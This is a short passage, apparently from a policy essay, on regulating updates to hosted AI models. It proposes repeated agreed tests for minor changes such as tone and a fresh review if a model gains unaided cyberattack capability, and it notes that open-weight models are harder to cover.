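The same approach could work for routine updates to a hosted model. A regulator might let a developer adjust the model's tone, provided the developer repeated agreed tests each time, but require a new review if the model gained the ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided. The approach would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because their users don't have to follow the developer's plan.
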